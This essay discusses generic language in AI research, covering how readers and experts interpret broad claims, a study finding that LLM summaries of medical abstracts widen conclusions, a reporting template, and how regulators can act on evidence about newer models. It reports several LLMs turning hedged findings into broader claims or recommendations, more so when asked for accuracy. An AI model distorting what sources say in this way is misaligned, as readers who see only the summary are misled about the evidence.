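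Even people who study generics find them hard to avoid. A commenter on *Recently in the sister blog* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, noticed that the abstract of DeJesus and colleagues' paper on generics describes what "readers" judged, although the participants were online workers and undergraduates.

Experts and the public also interpret the same generic differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how widely each of 18 findings from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale. Psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them broader than laypeople did.

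In *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, Lemeire explains how readers can interpret the same general claim differently, using the paper "Americans overestimate social class mobility" as an example. The study compared Americans' average estimate with the true figure. A social psychologist will understand the title as a statement about that average, while a newcomer may think it means that most Americans overestimate. "Chatbots harm learning" has the same ambiguity, because a trial can find a lower average score even if most students' scores didn't change.

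Lemeire nevertheless defends generics because they are short and let researchers agree on a broad fact while still disagreeing about the details. This is a good defence of a title that other specialists will read, but it is weaker for claims about AI risk, because many of the people who act on those claims are legislators, teachers and parents.

Writers are often advised to report findings in the past tense. Maureen Callanan contrasts "what 5-year-olds do" with what "the 5-year-olds in this study did". The evidence that this helps is mixed. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 people real health headlines and found that "Exercise helped teens quit smoking" seemed just as general as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking". Only adding "some" made the headlines seem less general, and only slightly. Peters and colleagues found that the past tense did make findings seem narrower, but the effect was about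 half a point larger among psychologists than among laypeople. A writer who wants the public to notice a limit should therefore state it explicitly.

Stating limits may reduce credibility less than researchers fear. In the same study, people rated findings stated in the past tense as very slightly more credible than generics. When asked how best to report a result, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic in 52% of its responses.

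### Summaries that widen a claim

Many people now read research through a chatbot's summary, which can add a further stretch. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about a stated number or group becomes a generic.
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one.
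- A description becomes a recommendation.

The table shows how many texts contained at least one of these broader kinds of conclusion, for 100 abstracts from leading medical journals and for summaries that newer models wrote in March 2025.

| Text | After a plain request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
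| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Three of the four models tested with both requests wrote broader summaries when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is only modestly reassuring about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did.

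The paper's numbers are easy to exaggerate. It describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but that figure compares odds, the number of texts with such a conclusion divided by the number without one. The share of texts with a broad conclusion was 20% for the abstracts and 89% for the summaries, about four and a half times as high. The same caution applies to the finding that LLM summaries of full medical articles were "nearly five times more likely" to generalize than summaries experts wrote for doctors.

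Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that part of a summary's purpose is to state findings more broadly. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and researchers routinely use the discussion section to say what their results might mean for other people and settings. Readers want some of that from a summary. Grawitch concludes that the study measured how closely the summaries kept to the wording of the originals, not whether the broader sentences were wrong.

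Grawitch is right about what the study measured, and Peters and Chin-Yee also say that broad conclusions are sometimes justified. But a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which ones are. In one of their examples, the original conclusion was that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. A doctor choosing a treatment might need all three details, while a curious reader might need none. A summary can reasonably leave out a detail that wouldn't change what its reader does, and much the same test applies to splitting a category.

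All these models are now old. Grawitch tried the study's prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't reliably get the same widening. The test used only one article, though, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal.

### A form of words for results

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for reporting a trial, with fields for the population, task, kind of AI access, effect size and its interval, outcome, comparison and study period. The template ends with a statement that generalization beyond a stated scope "requires additional evidence". According to the guidelines, a claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond the evidence.

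The template needs two changes for work on AI. The system's version and date should have their own place, because readers will need them within months. The ending should also say more. Every result requires additional evidence beyond its scope, so the sentence doesn't help a reader decide whether to apply this result to a new model. The researchers know their study best and should make a prediction:

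*In [month and year], [users] did [task] with [system, version and settings]. Their [outcome] was [size, with interval] higher or lower than that of [comparison group]. This probably also holds for [range of systems, users and settings], because [reason]. It may not hold if [feature] is different.*

The last two sentences are the most useful to other people and the easiest to get wrong. A researcher who writes "this probably also holds for other chatbots that give complete answers" has made a testable prediction.

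Even a well-worded estimate from one study is likely to shrink when the study is replicated. According to the guidelines, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

### Three claims rewritten

"Chatbots harm learning" could become this, based on the Turkish trial:

In a trial reported in 2024, students at a Turkish high school practised maths with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave complete answers, about half of them wrong. On an exam taken without AI straight afterwards, they scored 5.4 points lower out of 100 (95% interval 1.1 to 9.7) than students who had practised with a textbook and notes. A similar loss is likely wherever students can copy answers instead of working them out. The loss may be smaller if the chatbot is accurate, and it may disappear if the chatbot gives only hints.

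"LLMs teach novices to make viruses" changes more when we rewrite it to fit Active Site's laboratory trial:

> In a trial of leading mid-2025 models without safety classifiers, 5.2% of novices with LLMs completed three core laboratory tasks related to making a virus, compared with 6.6% of novices with only the internet. Across all five tasks, LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The result covers people with almost no laboratory experience. It probably understates how much 2026 models would help them, and the trial didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

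The original sentence stated confidently that the models helped, whereas the new version leaves open whether they helped at all. Revising "LLMs don't help novices in the laboratory" in the same way would produce exactly the same paragraph.

A claim about model behaviour may have no users, but it needs the prompt and the source of the test cases instead. "LLMs exaggerate science" could become:

In March 2025, researchers used a plain request on the public ChatGPT website to have ChatGPT-4o summarize 100 abstracts from leading medical journals. A generic claim, a present-tense result or a recommendation appeared in 65% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts, a difference of 45 percentage points (95% interval 34 to 56). The 65% figure doesn't carry over to other models, since newer models tested in the same way ranged from 31% to 89%. Other models of that period probably also widen claims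 somewhat, but current models need a new test.

Peters and Chin-Yee don't report that interval, but their counts are enough to calculate it. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the abstracts and narrowed 3, which gives a standard error of about 5.5 points.

These paragraphs are too long for a title, which should keep the details that would be most likely to reverse the answer if they changed. For the Turkish trial, those details are that the chatbot gave answers and that students took the exam without it, so a reasonable title would be "Practising with a chatbot that gave answers lowered later maths scores in a Turkish school". It leaves out the model, the interval and the textbook, which readers can find in the abstract.

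### Checking someone else's claim

A reader can work backwards from a loose claim by asking six questions in order:

1. What did the AI group get? Look for the model, its date and settings, and extras such as training.
2. What did the comparison group have?
3. What did the researchers measure, and could people use AI while they measured it?
4. How many systems and tasks did they test? Drawing conclusions about "AI assistance" from one model is common enough to have a name, mono-operation bias.
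5. Which difference between systems, users or settings could turn the harm into a benefit, or the reverse?
6. Would knowing about that difference change the decision?

The paper should give the first four answers. Without them, readers can't tell what the claim means. A chatbot's summary is a poor place to look for them, because Peters and Chin-Yee found that such summaries most often changed a claim by dropping this kind of limit.

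Suppose a head teacher reads that "AI feedback makes students worse writers". The claim is based on a hypothetical trial of 600 university students. Half got feedback from a chatbot that rewrote their drafts, and half got comments from a tutor. Two weeks later, the chatbot group's unaided essays were 0.20 standard deviations worse than the tutor group's (95% interval 0.04 to 0.36). The trial tested one chatbot and one essay question.

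The head teacher's first problem is the comparison. Her school can't afford tutors, so without the chatbot her students would get no comments, and a chatbot can be worse than a tutor but still better than nothing. Her second problem is the intervention, because students may learn more from a chatbot that comments on a draft than from one that rewrites it. Either difference could change whether the chatbot helps or harms learning.

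Whether she needs more evidence depends on her options. If the product has a setting that turns off rewriting, evidence about that setting could change her decision, and the trial gives her a good reason to turn rewriting off in the meantime. If she can only buy the product as it is or refuse it, she needs an estimate of its effect compared with no feedback, which this trial doesn't provide. A university that already employs tutors and is thinking of replacing them with this chatbot can act on the trial with almost no further evidence.

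Without the sixth question, people could use the fifth as an excuse to dismiss any study, because anyone can think of a difference between a study and the case at hand. For example, the students in the trial were older than the head teacher's, but that is a reason to set the result aside only if age plausibly changes the effect enough to alter what she should do.

### "That was an old model"

The strongest objection to demanding detail is that it helps developers dismiss any finding they dislike. New models come out faster than researchers can finish a laboratory trial, so a developer can often truthfully say that the trial tested an old model. If the trial used a current model, the developer can say that the users or prompts were unusual. *Principles and Guidelines* says that a single study should count as evidence about "a specific configuration" and not about AI in general. Taken literally,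 this rule lets a company ignore every earlier study by changing the configuration. The same company may still cite one trial to advertise that "AI tutors raise scores".

Some of these dismissals are fair. For instance, an accurate chatbot might have done less harm than the Turkish one. But a model's age doesn't show whether the effect has since grown or shrunk. On the medical abstracts, LLaMA's share of broad conclusions rose from 51% to 89% between versions 2 and 3.3, and Claude's rose from 19% to 40% between versions 2 and 3.7. An old biology trial may even understate the danger.

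The objection that users are unusual is weakest against claims about severe misuse, because these claims are about unusual users, such as the very few people who want to build a biological weapon.

One reply to the objection is to agree in advance on which differences would matter. Before a trial of a homework chatbot, the researchers and the developer could write down that the result will apply to later versions until one gives complete answers to fewer than 10% of homework requests or has an error rate below 5%. A new version number alone would then not be enough to dismiss the result.

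Nobody can list every difference that will matter, which weakens this reply. A later version might remember each student's mistakes from week to week, which could change its effect even though neither condition has been met. Developers can also satisfy the list without fixing the problem. A chatbot that spreads a solution over three messages might no longer count as giving complete answers, but students could copy the solution just as easily. A developer who expects a bad result may also refuse to agree to a list.

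Another reply is to put the burden of proof on whoever says a difference matters. This is often fair, because the developer has the new model, the usage logs and the money. If the developer says its new tutor no longer harms learning, it can publish how often the tutor gives away answers, or pay for an independent trial.

However, the same rule protects reassuring findings if it applies to everyone. A developer could keep citing Active Site's finding of no large effect on novices until someone paid for another expensive trial and proved that newer models were different. For severe risks, it is safer to presume that findings of harm carry over to new models and that findings of safety don't. This presumption is based on which mistake would be worse, and it isn't evidence that the harm is real. It can also be unfair to a small developer with a better product and no money for a trial.

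The remaining reply is to act on the whole class when waiting is costly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a new chatbot that gives answers lowers exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a 40% chance that it raises them by 0.1. A trial would take a year. The regulator could require the chatbot to give only hints during that year, which we'll assume neither helps nor harms:

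expected loss avoided = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

expected gain given up = 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

Acting now is better, as it would be at any chance of harm above one in three. The case for acting early is even stronger when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a company releases a dangerous model for anyone to download.

The calculation depends on the 60%, which comes from grouping the new chatbot with the old ones that gave answers. The developer may say that it belongs with accurate tutors, which would suggest a lower number, and the regulator can't settle this by arithmetic. A rule for a whole class also restricts its best members, and temporary rules tend to stay in force. The regulator can reduce both problems by setting an expiry date and exempting any product whose developer shows that it lacks the harmful feature. Somebody independent would have to check that evidence, and the exemption would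 work only if the test reliably detected the feature.
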